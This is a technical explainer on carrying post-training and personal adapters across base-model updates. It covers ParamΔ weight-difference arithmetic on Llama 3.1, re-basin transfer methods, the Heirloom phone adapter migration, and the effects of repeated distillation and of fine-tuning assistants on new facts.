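One of Shravan's early attempts at the 120B model started with some weights missing but did not crash. A checkpoint file stores each array of weights under a name. The first conversion program enlarged the 9B model's arrays and saved them under their old names. The 120B model's code organised its layers differently, so some names no longer matched. For example, the file might contain "layers.3.query" while the new model's code looks up "stack.layers.3.query".

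The loading function was in a permissive mode that skips unmatched names without raising an error. The affected parts of the model simply kept their random starting weights. The usual checks did not reveal the problem:

- The file existed and had the expected size, because the arrays were in it under the wrong names.
- The model had the right number of weights, because random weights count too.
- Training started normally, with a plausible loss.

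The only sign of the incorrect load was a first-step loss of about 2.95, compared with about 2.55 for a correct load. A developer could easily mistake this difference for ordinary variation between starts.

Shravan fixed the problem by reversing the direction of the conversion:

1. Create the new model.
2. Go through the new model's own list of names.
3. For each name, find the old array that belongs there, or build it from old arrays.
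4. Save the result under the new name.
5. Load the file in strict mode, which stops with an error if any name is missing or unexpected.

With this method, a forgotten array stops the conversion before any training money is spent. The released 120B model came from the corrected program.

Strict loading checks only names and shapes, so it cannot detect an array with the wrong contents. OpenAI's surgery allowed a stronger test, because most of its edits were supposed to leave the network's outputs unchanged, which developers can check directly. Randomising half of each copied expert changes the outputs even when the program works correctly, so Shravan had to judge the result of that step by its loss.

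## Adding old post-training to a new base model: Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

A new base model lacks the post-training that turned the old one into an assistant, and repeating that work is expensive. Meta used 10 million hand-annotated examples to tune Llama 3, according to Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. A company that has specialised someone else's model faces a similar task whenever a new base appears, and may no longer have its training data. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, propose adding the weight differences from the old post-training to the new base model, which requires no further training.

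### The ParamΔ formula

The calculation combines three saved models:

new tuned model = new base + (old tuned model − old base)

It treats every weight separately, as in this invented example with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Old tuned model | 0.53 | −0.26 | 0.90 |
| Difference | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0 |
| New base | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
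| New tuned model | 0.61 | −0.21 | 0.70 |

Post-training the new base in the usual way would give somewhat different weights, because the gradients depend on the starting weights. The method assumes that the old changes are close enough to those that post-training the new base would produce.

Both base models need the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, so that every old weight has a counterpart. They also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because each row of the embedding table corresponds to one token. Cao and colleagues state these conditions and allow the new base to be either trained further from the old one or pretrained from scratch. Later experiments suggest a third condition, that both bases descend from the same earlier weights.

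In earlier work, Ilharco and colleagues called a weight difference a *task vector*. Adding several task vectors to one base combines skills, and subtracting one suppresses a learned behaviour. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) review this *task arithmetic* in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. *Chat Vector* (2023) applied the idea to a changed base by adding the difference between Llama 2 and its chat version to copies of Llama 2 that had been further pretrained in Traditional Chinese or Korean. The resulting models could follow instructions. A Chinese model built on Mistral scored higher on a chat benchmark with Mistral's own chat difference than with its developers' instruction tuning.

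### Results for Llama 3.1

Meta published Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights, each as a base model and an assistant. Cao and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3 base weights from the Llama 3 assistant weights, added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base, and ran 12 tests, five of which show the range of results. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length, MATH contains hard mathematics problems, and API Bank tests the use of software tools.

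| Test | Size | Llama 3 assistant | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + old difference | Official Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8B | 66.2 | 32.3 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| | 70B | 81.5 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| MMLU | 8B | 68.5 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| | 70B | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval | 8B | 62.2 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 69.5 |
| | 70B | 80.5 | 39.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 8B | 27.6 | 11.3 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
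| | 70B | 50.0 | 16.2 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| API Bank | 8B | 48.9 | 24.8 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| | 70B | 85.2 | 13.3 | 82.9 | 90.0 |

Adding the old post-training to the new base model produced a working assistant without further training. At 8B, this assistant scored slightly higher than the official one on IFEval. All the published IFEval scores are multiples of 1/130, so the test probably had 130 items and the lead was probably one item.

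Cao and colleagues report that the 70B model reaches about 95% of the official assistant's performance on average. That figure is fair, since the ratio of its score to the official assistant's averages 94% over all 12 tests. For the 8B model, the average ratio is 90%, but it is only 58% on MATH and 63% on API Bank.

However, the old Llama 3 assistant, unchanged, already reaches 94% of the official model's scores at 70B and 89% at 8B. The 70B model with the added difference beat the old assistant on three tests, tied on two and lost on seven. A high average therefore mostly reflects how similarly Meta's two assistants scored on these tests.

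The large gaps appear where Meta's newer post-training added new skills. On MATH and API Bank, the combined models stayed within about three points of the old assistant, while the official 8B model scored 20 to 30 points higher. Cao and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3.1's more thorough post-training explains part of the gap.

Jindal and colleagues had already tested this on the 8B models by swapping the post-training differences in both directions. Averaged over 16 scores, the Llama 3 assistant got 62.9 and the Llama 3.1 assistant got 64.4. The old base with the new post-training got 64.3, and the new base with the old post-training got 62.0. On these tests, nearly all of the improvement between the two assistants came from post-training, and the formula can only reuse post-training that has already been done.

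Cao and colleagues estimate the loss in transfer at only about 2%. They predict each combined score by adding the old assistant's gain over its own base to the new base's score. This explains over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements at each model size, but it fails badly on some tests. For API Bank at 70B, it predicts 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6, while the real score was 82.9. Base models' scores on such tests are erratic, probably because base models often fail to answer in the required form. For example, on one set of school mathematics problems, the 70B Llama 3 base solved 4.4% while the 8B base solved 50.3%.

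### Four uses of the difference

Cao and colleagues recommend the method for four situations:

- *General post-training.* A developer adds the previous assistant's difference to a new base, as with Llama 3.1.
- *Specialised tuning.* A company adds the difference from its own specialised model to a new base.
- *Further pretraining.* A developer trains a base model on new documents and then restores its assistant skills by adding the existing difference.
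- *Combination.* A company adds part of its own specialised difference and part of the new official assistant's difference to the new base.

They tested specialised tuning and combination on a medical model that other developers had tuned from Llama 3 8B. The averages below cover six medical tests and eight general ones, leaving out a ninth general test because its published scores for the medical models are identical to those of another test.

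| Model | Medical tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 assistant | 77.5 | 58.3 |
| Original medical model | 93.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base + medical difference | 89.8 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base + half of the medical and half of the Llama 3.1 difference | 84.1 | 63.7 |

Moving the medical difference to Llama 3.1 kept about four fifths of the medical advantage over the general assistant and improved general skills. The half-and-half mixture did best on the general tests but lost more than half of the medical advantage. The medical result is more useful than the one for general post-training because Meta's official Llama 3.1 assistant can't replace a company's private specialisation.

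Cao and colleagues wrote a short document about an invented neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy and continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base models on it. After they added back the Llama 3.1 post-training difference, the models of both sizes answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him correctly, while the official assistants answered none correctly. Most general scores barely changed, but at 8B the score on a tool-use test fell from 67.9 to 56.5 and the HumanEval score fell from 69.5 to 60.4.

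Jindal and colleagues used far more new text, up to a billion tokens of news. After training on that much news, the Llama 3 base with its old difference added averaged 63.1, about the same as the original assistant. Training the assistant directly on the news lowered its average to 58.0. The restored model lost some precision. It solved 73% of school mathematics problems, but only 50% when answers were matched more strictly. The original assistant scored 75% by both measures.

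### Why a simple addition can work

Cao and colleagues suggest that different kinds of training change a model's weights in nearly orthogonal directions, so adding one set of changes leaves the others undisturbed. They compare directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The changes from training a Llama model to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a similarity close to 0 with those from Meta's post-training. The changes that produced the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 assistants were noticeably similar, which the researchers attribute to shared training data. They also found larger changes in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights.

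The near-zero similarities are weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 8 billion weights typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.00001 of zero. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) provides a better test of how training data affects the direction in which weights move. It branched language models off a shared training run and trained them on five different mixtures of data. After subtracting the drift common to all the branches, it found that models trained on the same mixture had moved in strongly aligned directions, while models trained on different mixtures had moved in nearly orthogonal ones.

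This supports the claim that similar data produce similar changes, but it doesn't explain the Llama result. The Llama method combines a post-training difference with a change in the base, while Cao and colleagues only compared post-training differences with one another. Orthogonal changes can also interact. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by one weight and its output by another, and both weights are 1. For an input of 1, raising either weight to 2 raises the result from 1 to 2. These two changes are orthogonal, but making both raises the result to 4, whereas adding their separate effects would give 3.

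A simpler explanation is that post-training changes the weights very little, and the effects of small changes roughly add up. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models with their assistant versions. The average change ranged from 0.6% to 15.6% of the size of the weights, and was 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) found that adapters, which also make small changes, can still work after the base model is updated. They trained adapters for seven tasks on Mistral-7B, continued pretraining the base model on another data set, and attached the old adapters to the result. On six tasks, the old adapters' accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of adapters retrained on the new base. On the seventh, school mathematics, the old adapter scored higher, at 41.3% against 35.0%.

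Khan and colleagues explain this by showing that the difference between an old and a retrained adapter is tiny compared with the whole model. This is not enough to explain the result, because an adapter is also tiny compared with the whole model, yet removing it lowers accuracy a lot. On a test of textual inference, the updated base scored 89.2% with the old adapter and 75.1% without an adapter.

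### Base models with different starting points

Networks trained from different random weights can learn the same features in a different order. Adding the weight changes from tuning one network to the other can then change the wrong units. For example, suppose a network has two positive inputs and two hidden units. In base A, unit 1 takes the first input and unit 2 the second, and the output is 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2. Base B computes the same function with the two units swapped. If tuning A raises unit 1's weight on the first input by 0.5, adding that change to B alters the unit that takes the second input.

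| | Output |
|---|---|
| Both bases before tuning | 3 × first input − 2 × second input |
| Base A after tuning | 4.5 × first input − 2 × second input |
| Base B with the difference added directly | 2 × first input − 2 × second input |
| Base B with the difference moved to the matching unit | 4.5 × first input − 2 × second input |

Direct addition weakened the response that tuning had strengthened. Similarity falls just as sharply in real models. When Wang shuffled the 8,960 feed-forward units in one layer of a Qwen model without changing what the layer computed, the cosine similarity between that layer's feed-forward weights and the assistant's fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

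This makes it very likely that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share a starting point. If Meta had pretrained the second base from new random weights, its units would not line up with those of the first, and the two assistants' differences would have looked unrelated even with identical post-training data. The formula's success on this pair is therefore no evidence that it would work on a base pretrained from scratch. Jindal and colleagues saw almost no improvement from swapping differences between the 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5. Adding the Qwen 2 difference raised the Qwen 2.5 base's score from 51.2 to 51.4, while the official assistant scored 53.7. They suggest the models' small size as the reason, but unrelated starting weights would produce the same result.

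*Re-basin* methods match up the units of the two base models before adding the difference. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues developed one for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their method, TransFusion, works as follows:

1. It pairs the attention heads of the two bases. Each head is a separate group of units, so mixing units from different heads would break the computation. To compare heads, the method uses the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same however the units are ordered.
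2. It pairs the units inside each matched pair of heads, and the units in the feed-forward layers, by looking for the order that makes the weights most alike.
3. It reorders the connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, so that the two signals still line up when the network adds them.
4. It applies the same reordering to the old difference and adds the result to the new base.

Re-basin uses no data, and one matching between the old and new bases works for every weight difference taken from the old base. The researchers tested it on CLIP, an image model, with two sets of weights pretrained on different image collections. On satellite photographs, the new base scored 49.0% without tuning, 41.4% after plain addition and 54.0% after re-basin. On photographs of house numbers, the three scores were 46.0%, 24.0% and 49.6%. In both cases, plain addition also lowered the score on an unrelated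 set of images by about 16 points, while re-basin lowered it by less than half a point.

Re-basin thus prevents the damage but transfers little skill. It also needs two models of the same shape and a well-tuned source. For textures, where the source model reached only 75% accuracy, the gain was 0.2 points. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, compared several methods on eight image tasks with another pair of CLIP models:

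| Method | Labelled examples per class | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New base without tuning | 0 | 62.2 |
| Plain addition | 0 | 54.2 |
| TransFusion | 0 | 63.7 |
| GradFix | 5 | 70.8 |
| BiCo | 5 | 80.0 |
| Full fine-tuning of the new base | All | 92.9 |

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on TransFusion, present GradFix in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*. GradFix calculates the new base's gradients on a few labelled examples and keeps only the old changes that would lower the new model's loss. In most of the tests, it beat fine-tuning on the same examples. Between two versions of the language model T5, it raised average accuracy from 43.5% to 58.5% with 50 examples per class, though full fine-tuning reached 89.4%.

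Gradient descent builds each layer's weight change from products of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its output. BiCo, the method of Son and colleagues, therefore uses a few examples to estimate two rotations, one that matches the two models' layer inputs and one that matches their output gradients. The rotations can also connect layers of different widths. Moving weight differences to a wider image model with 100 examples raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, compared with 92.9% for full fine-tuning. An earlier method from *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), which matches only the layers' inputs and outputs, reached 61.5% in the same test. All these experiments moved single skills, mostly classification, so they don't show whether alignment could transfer an assistant's complete post-training between unrelated bases.

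### Several updates in a row

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then continued the base model's pretraining on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After each stage, they attached the same adapter to the updated base and tested the model on MMLU. Each updated base with the adapter did worse than the original base with the adapter, but better than the updated base alone.

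The fourth version had been trained the longest but did best of the four, so the damage did not simply grow with further training. This may be because news resembles the text on which Meta pretrained Llama. The updates were simulated and lasted only 6,000 steps each, so they may not predict what happens over several commercial releases.

Xu and colleagues also found that adding changes at full strength can work poorly. In another experiment, they built a starting point for a new adapter by mixing the old adapter with the base model's own weight change. Accuracy on a set of newsgroup posts was 35.6% with both at full strength, and 77.2% with 0.6 times the base's change and 1.9 times the adapter. Cao and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3.1 performed about equally well over a wide range of strengths, usually with a peak near 1. The best strength evidently depends on the update, and finding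 it requires test data.

ReLoRA searches for the mixture as a hyperparameter and then trains the adapter briefly, with a penalty that at first holds it close to its starting point and is later relaxed. This reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. Weight differences can also initialise distillation. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) distilled into one post-trained version of Qwen3-4B and used the resulting weight change to initialise the others. The change from the "thinking" version gave results as good as distilling into each version directly.

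Continued pretraining can change a base model so much that adding the weight differences from its old post-training is no longer safe. Qwen's developers made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base further on large amounts of code. Wang found a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 between the Qwen2.5 base models and their specialised code and mathematics versions, compared with more than 0.99 between base models and ordinary assistants. Averaging the weights of a small Qwen base with those of its code or mathematics version produced a model with a far higher loss than either, whereas averaging a base with its assistant usually did no harm.

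Old post-training cannot be added directly to a new base with a different number of layers and a different vocabulary, as in the phone upgrades *Heirloom* describes.

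## Moving a personal adapter to a new base model: Heirloom

Chen and colleagues built Heirloom to carry a phone user's adapter to a new base model whose layers no longer match it. The phone's maker trains a *vendor's adapter* for some task on public data and ships it with the base model. The phone then trains that adapter further on the user's history, such as the tags the user has given to films, to produce a personal adapter.

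Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and according to its documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the base model. App developers can retrain their adapters on servers after every change, but they cannot do this for personal adapters, because the private data should stay on the phone.

The main test was movie tagging, in which the model reads a film's description and predicts which of 15 tags the user would choose. The data came from 19 real users with 92 to 251 films each. The researchers trained on three quarters of each user's films and tested on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter they held out.

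### Why the old adapter does not load

The experiments covered three upgrades to a new generation and one *refresh*, which changed the weights but kept the architecture and vocabulary.

| Change of base model | Layers | Layers with standard attention | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 28 → 24 | 28 → 6 | 151,936 → 248,320 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 → 32 | 36 → 8 | 151,936 → 248,320 |
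| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 | 32,064 → 200,064 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (refresh) | 36 → 36 | 36 → 36 | 151,936 → 151,936 |

The Qwen3-1.7B adapter changes the query, key, value and output matrices of all 28 attention layers. Qwen3.5-2B has only 24 layers, and 18 of them use linear attention, which lacks the same query, key and value matrices. The feed-forward matrices have the same shape in both models but receive different inputs.

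The new vocabulary does not by itself stop the adapter from loading, because the adapter does not change the embedding table. But the two models' outputs cannot be compared token by token, because the same token ID now stands for a different piece of text.

Phi-4-mini keeps the number of layers but reorganises its attention heads, so only some of the old adapter's matrices fit. Copying those matrices raised accuracy by 0.3 points over the new base with no adapter. Chen and colleagues also tried LoRASuite, a formula for converting adapter weights between architectures, which they had to implement from the published equations. Accuracy fell from 26.3% without an adapter to 8.9%. They traced most of the loss to a step that multiplies the adapter by transposed weight matrices where an exact conversion would need inverses. In the first layer, this step enlarged part of the adapter by a factor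 of 610 on average.

### Falling back, copying or retraining

The simplest fallback is the new vendor's adapter, which contains nothing about the user. It scored below the old personal model by 15.4 points on the smaller Qwen upgrade, 12.1 on the larger one and 13.7 on the Phi upgrade.

After a refresh the old adapter still loads, but it fits the new weights less well. Copied onto the refreshed Qwen3-4B, it lost 7.2 points and got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The vendor's adapter did worse, losing 14.3 points. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) had already described negative flips, where correct answers become wrong, in task adapters after base-model updates. It reduced these flips by up to 40% with an additional "compatibility adapter", but its training uses labelled data.

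The damage can be much larger than in the PortLLM experiments, which only simulated an update. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, moved adapters between two real releases, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Accuracy (%) | Old adapter, old base | Old adapter, new base | Trans-PEFT adapter, new base | Adapter retrained on new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (average of eight sets) | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
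| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 75.0 |

The copied adapter's mathematics score halved, but its programming score rose, probably because the new base was better at code. Trans-PEFT, the method Gu and colleagues propose, prepares an adapter for later updates. During training it randomly switches off units in the feed-forward layers, or a whole such layer, so that the adapter relies less on knowledge that an update may move. It worked well here, but a developer has to use it before the update, and it assumes the architecture stays the same.

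Retraining on the full labelled history beat the old personal model by 2.4 points in the smaller Qwen upgrade and by 2.3 in the larger one. But retraining many adapters takes a company a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours after every update. A phone would have to keep every tag the user ever chose in case of a future upgrade, though the films themselves may remain in an app. Putting the user's eight most similar labelled films into each prompt also requires the tags, and it left accuracy 6.2 to 15.0 points below the old personal model.

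### The old model as a teacher

Heirloom treats the old base with its personal adapter as a teacher. It works in two phases:

1. The old personal model processes a set of prompts once, and the phone records its answers. The prompts are up to 128 of the user's past inputs without their labels. If the phone has kept no inputs, it uses 512 public examples from the vendor or 512 that the new base model generates itself.
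2. The phone unloads the old base and loads the new one. It then trains a new adapter, starting from the vendor's, until the new model's answers match the recorded ones.

Unloading the old model matters because the two may not fit in memory together. In the larger Qwen upgrade, training the new adapter left 2.2 gigabytes free, but the old base model needs 3.9. The recorded answers for 128 films take up less than four kilobytes.

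The different vocabularies are not a problem, because Heirloom compares probabilities over the task's labels. At the point where the answer starts, each model has a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Heirloom reads only the scores of the tokens that begin the 15 tags and converts them into probabilities:

p(tag | film) = exp(z of that tag's first token) / sum of exp(z) over the first tokens of all 15 tags

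Each model uses its own tokenizer to find each label's first token, so both produce 15 comparable numbers. This works only if every label begins with a different token. Phi-3.5 puts the same blank token before every digit, so for ratings from one to five, Heirloom reads the scores one position later.

Training then minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the student's probabilities, p_S, from the teacher's, p_T, averaged over the prompts:

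KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = sum over tags of p_T(tag) × log(p_T(tag) / p_S(tag))

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. An invented case with three tags shows what it adds to copying the teacher's chosen tag:

| | Dark comedy | Violence | Romance | Divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
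| Student A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

All three models would tag this film "dark comedy". Training on that tag alone would favour student B, which gives "dark comedy" a higher probability than student A does. The divergence favours student A, because B no longer reflects that this user might well have chosen "violence". In the experiments, matching all 15 probabilities gave 1.8 to 3.3 points higher accuracy than training on the top tag.

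For free text such as headlines, the old model writes an answer of up to 32 tokens, and the new model trains on that text tokenized with its own vocabulary.

### Choosing the training length without labels

Heirloom chooses how long to train by setting aside a fifth of the prompts, training on the others, and measuring the divergence from the teacher on the set-aside prompts after 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes. It then trains a new adapter on all the prompts for the number of passes that gave the lowest divergence. It has no labels, so it can't use the normal method of stopping when accuracy on held-out labelled examples stops improving. Agreement with the teacher on the training prompts doesn't show when to stop either, because it tends to keep improving however long training lasts.

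Accuracy with this choice was within 0.9 points of the best single training length, which the researchers could identify only from the test labels. For movie tagging with stored inputs, always using eight passes worked about as well and avoided the extra run.

### Accuracy and changed answers

The table gives accuracy on movie tagging, with negative flips in brackets as a percentage of the old personal model's correct answers.

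| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| Vendor's adapter | 38.9 (47) | 46.7 (38) | 43.3 (38) |
| Retraining with labels | 56.7 (21) | 61.2 (15) | 57.2 (17) |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | 56.2 (14) | 59.5 (15) | 56.7 (13) |
| Heirloom, public prompts | 53.8 (14) | 58.0 (13) | 55.1 (13) |
| Heirloom, self-generated prompts | 53.1 (16) | 56.7 (15) | 54.9 (15) |
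| Stored inputs, non-personal teacher | 43.7 (37) | 43.9 (40) | 43.0 (37) |

With stored inputs, Heirloom kept the old model's accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining. The differences between the two methods are too small to rank them, because there were only 19 users and repeating the same retraining run changed a user's accuracy by two to three points on average.

The last row shows that the knowledge came from the personal adapter. When the researchers kept the same films and training but used the old base with the vendor's adapter as the teacher, most of the personalisation disappeared.

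Stored inputs work so well partly because the old adapter trained on the same films. It largely reproduces the tags the user chose for them, so Heirloom recovers many of the tags the phone deleted. Deleting the tags therefore protects the user less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter retains information about the tags and that attacks can target it.

On two of the three upgrades, Heirloom broke fewer correct answers than retraining did, because it imitates the old model's decisions. For the same reason, it keeps more of the old model's mistakes, which retraining on the user's real tags can correct.

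### Longer histories, free text and missing inputs

Heirloom's results were weaker when the prompts covered less of the user's history. In the product ratings task, the model predicts a score from one to five from the text of a review, and each of the 100 users had 450 training reviews. In the larger Qwen upgrade, the old personal model scored 73.8%. Heirloom scored 72.9% with 128 stored reviews and was less accurate than the old model for 67 users. With all 450 reviews it reached 74.5%, compared with 75.1% for retraining with labels.

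Keeping the labels had a clearer advantage in headline writing. Headlines were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the user's own headline the model reproduces in the same order, on a scale up to 100. All the scores were low. In the larger Qwen upgrade, the vendor's adapter scored 12.1, the old personal model 13.4, Heirloom with 512 stored articles 13.6 and retraining 14.6. In both Qwen upgrades, nine of the ten users did better with retraining. A single written headline also gives the student less information than a full set of probabilities.

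Accuracy on movie tagging was 1.5 to 3.1 points lower without stored inputs than with them. Selecting synthetic prompts more carefully did not close this gap. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), a method for moving a fine-tuned model's knowledge to a different base, keeps the prompts on which the fine-tuned model and its original base differ most in the probability they assign to an answer. Heirloom's accuracy was 1.2 to 3.1 points lower with an adapted version of this filter than with unfiltered prompts. The filtered and unfiltered prompts came from different pools, so the filter may not be the only cause.

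### What a migration costs

On a OnePlus 15 phone, Heirloom took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery to complete the larger Qwen upgrade for a user with the median of 83 stored films. Retraining with labels took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, mainly because it needed two passes through the data, while Heirloom used eight. Choosing the training length on the phone would have raised Heirloom's time to 71 minutes.

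For users with no stored inputs, moving the adapter takes more time and battery power and gives a worse result. Four passes through the 512 public prompts would take about two hours and 60% of a full charge. The extra run to choose the length raises the estimate to 14.8 hours and about four full charges, so this version would not finish overnight.

These measurements come from phones, while the accuracy figures come from graphics processors. Adapters trained on phones gave the same answer as those trained on graphics processors for 891 of 919 test items.

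### When every teacher was once a student

Chen and colleagues tested single upgrades and left successive generations for later work. In a series of upgrades, the first student would become the second teacher, carrying any mistakes it had acquired. QDagger's students eventually stop imitating and learn from rewards, which can correct inherited mistakes, but Heirloom's students imitate throughout and have no reward signal.

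If every upgrade broke 14% of the originally correct answers that were still correct, about 47% (0.86⁵) would survive five upgrades. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the same uncertain answers may flip repeatedly and later upgrades may restore some. Labels that users add by tagging films between upgrades could also correct part of the drift. Average accuracy might not show the loss.

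Experiments on repeated distillation suggest that inherited behaviour usually persists or fades. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. Each model then generated training examples for the next, which started from a fresh copy of the original model. A trait could hold steady for at least 20 cycles when each cycle had enough examples, but with few examples the outcome was erratic and the trait often faded. In a variant where the models generated whole documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Heirloom's results on product ratings also suggest that having enough examples matters.

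Traits did grow reliably when the weights carried over from one cycle to the next and each cycle trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original weights in every cycle mostly removed this effect. Heirloom resembles the restarted chains because every new adapter starts from the vendor's adapter. A user's quirks should therefore be more likely to fade than to grow.

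*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) followed a trait through ten generations of student models whose training data never mentioned it. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to name the owl whenever a prompt asked for an animal. These teachers then continued number sequences, and a filter kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on those outputs, then used it to generate the numbers for the next copy. The teachers named the owl every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 answers.

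Heirloom would probably lose less per step, because it passes on the user's preferences openly. But every student in the number experiment shared the same base model, an advantage that phones lack, and earlier work by others found that such hidden transmission requires a shared or closely matched base. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three teachers because they produced many usable sequences, so the rates describe those chains rather than a typical one.

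The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the instruction it receives before every conversation. But the tenth generation's internal activations still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the first teachers' did. A developer who tests only a model's answers could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Whether a chain preserves anything in the long run may depend on what happens at each step. *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) models repeated distillation mathematically and finds that chains settle into fixed states. Under some conditions, such as when each model is smaller than the last, the final state is the same whatever the first teacher was like. Under others, the chain stably passes down the first teacher's reliability and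 safety properties.

How often the teacher is replaced also matters. In *Spatial-OPSD* (2026), a vision-language model learned spatial reasoning in rounds from an earlier copy of itself. Performance collapsed when the teacher was replaced after every training step, and stopped improving after the first round when the teacher was never replaced. It kept improving when the teacher changed only between rounds. Heirloom's teacher also stays fixed during each upgrade, but the spatial experiment measured improvement at a skill, whereas Heirloom aims to stay faithful to one user's preferences.

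Distillation can quickly pass a teacher's specific mistakes to the student. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied distillation in which the student generates its own answers and trains on the teacher's probabilities for them. When a Qwen3 student already made the teacher's error in at least 0.11% of its answers, it reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that started without the error did not acquire it. Heirloom probably offers less protection against new errors, because it trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every tag, including wrong tags the student would never have chosen.

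A phone could avoid the chain by keeping the first teacher's recorded probabilities and training every later adapter on them. They would take only a few kilobytes and would work with any vocabulary, as long as the set of tags stayed the same. Heirloom deletes them after each migration, and keeping them would weaken its privacy protection, because for stored films they are close to a list of the user's choices.

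## Teaching a finished assistant new facts without losing its skills

Heirloom preserves a user's preferences when the base model changes. Developers also face the reverse task of updating an assistant's knowledge without otherwise changing the assistant. A language model's pretraining text doesn't cover events after developers collected it, or include a company's internal documents. Developers can train the base model on the new text and then restore the assistant's skills, for instance by adding back the weight difference between the old assistant and its base model. A common shortcut is to fine-tune the finished assistant on the new text.

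### The skills that fine-tuning damages

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, measured the cost of this shortcut. They took four assistants with 3 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen and Llama families and trained each one, in a single pass, on 5,000 invented news articles that changed facts about the world. They then asked 500 multiple-choice questions about the changed facts and ran seven tests of general skills. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

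| Test (% correct) | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | not tested | 15.5 | 40.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
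| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

The assistant learned many of the new facts, but it lost 15 points on IFEval and half its mathematics score. Across the four models, the loss on IFEval ranged from 8 to 17 points. Scores on the last four tests mostly changed much less.

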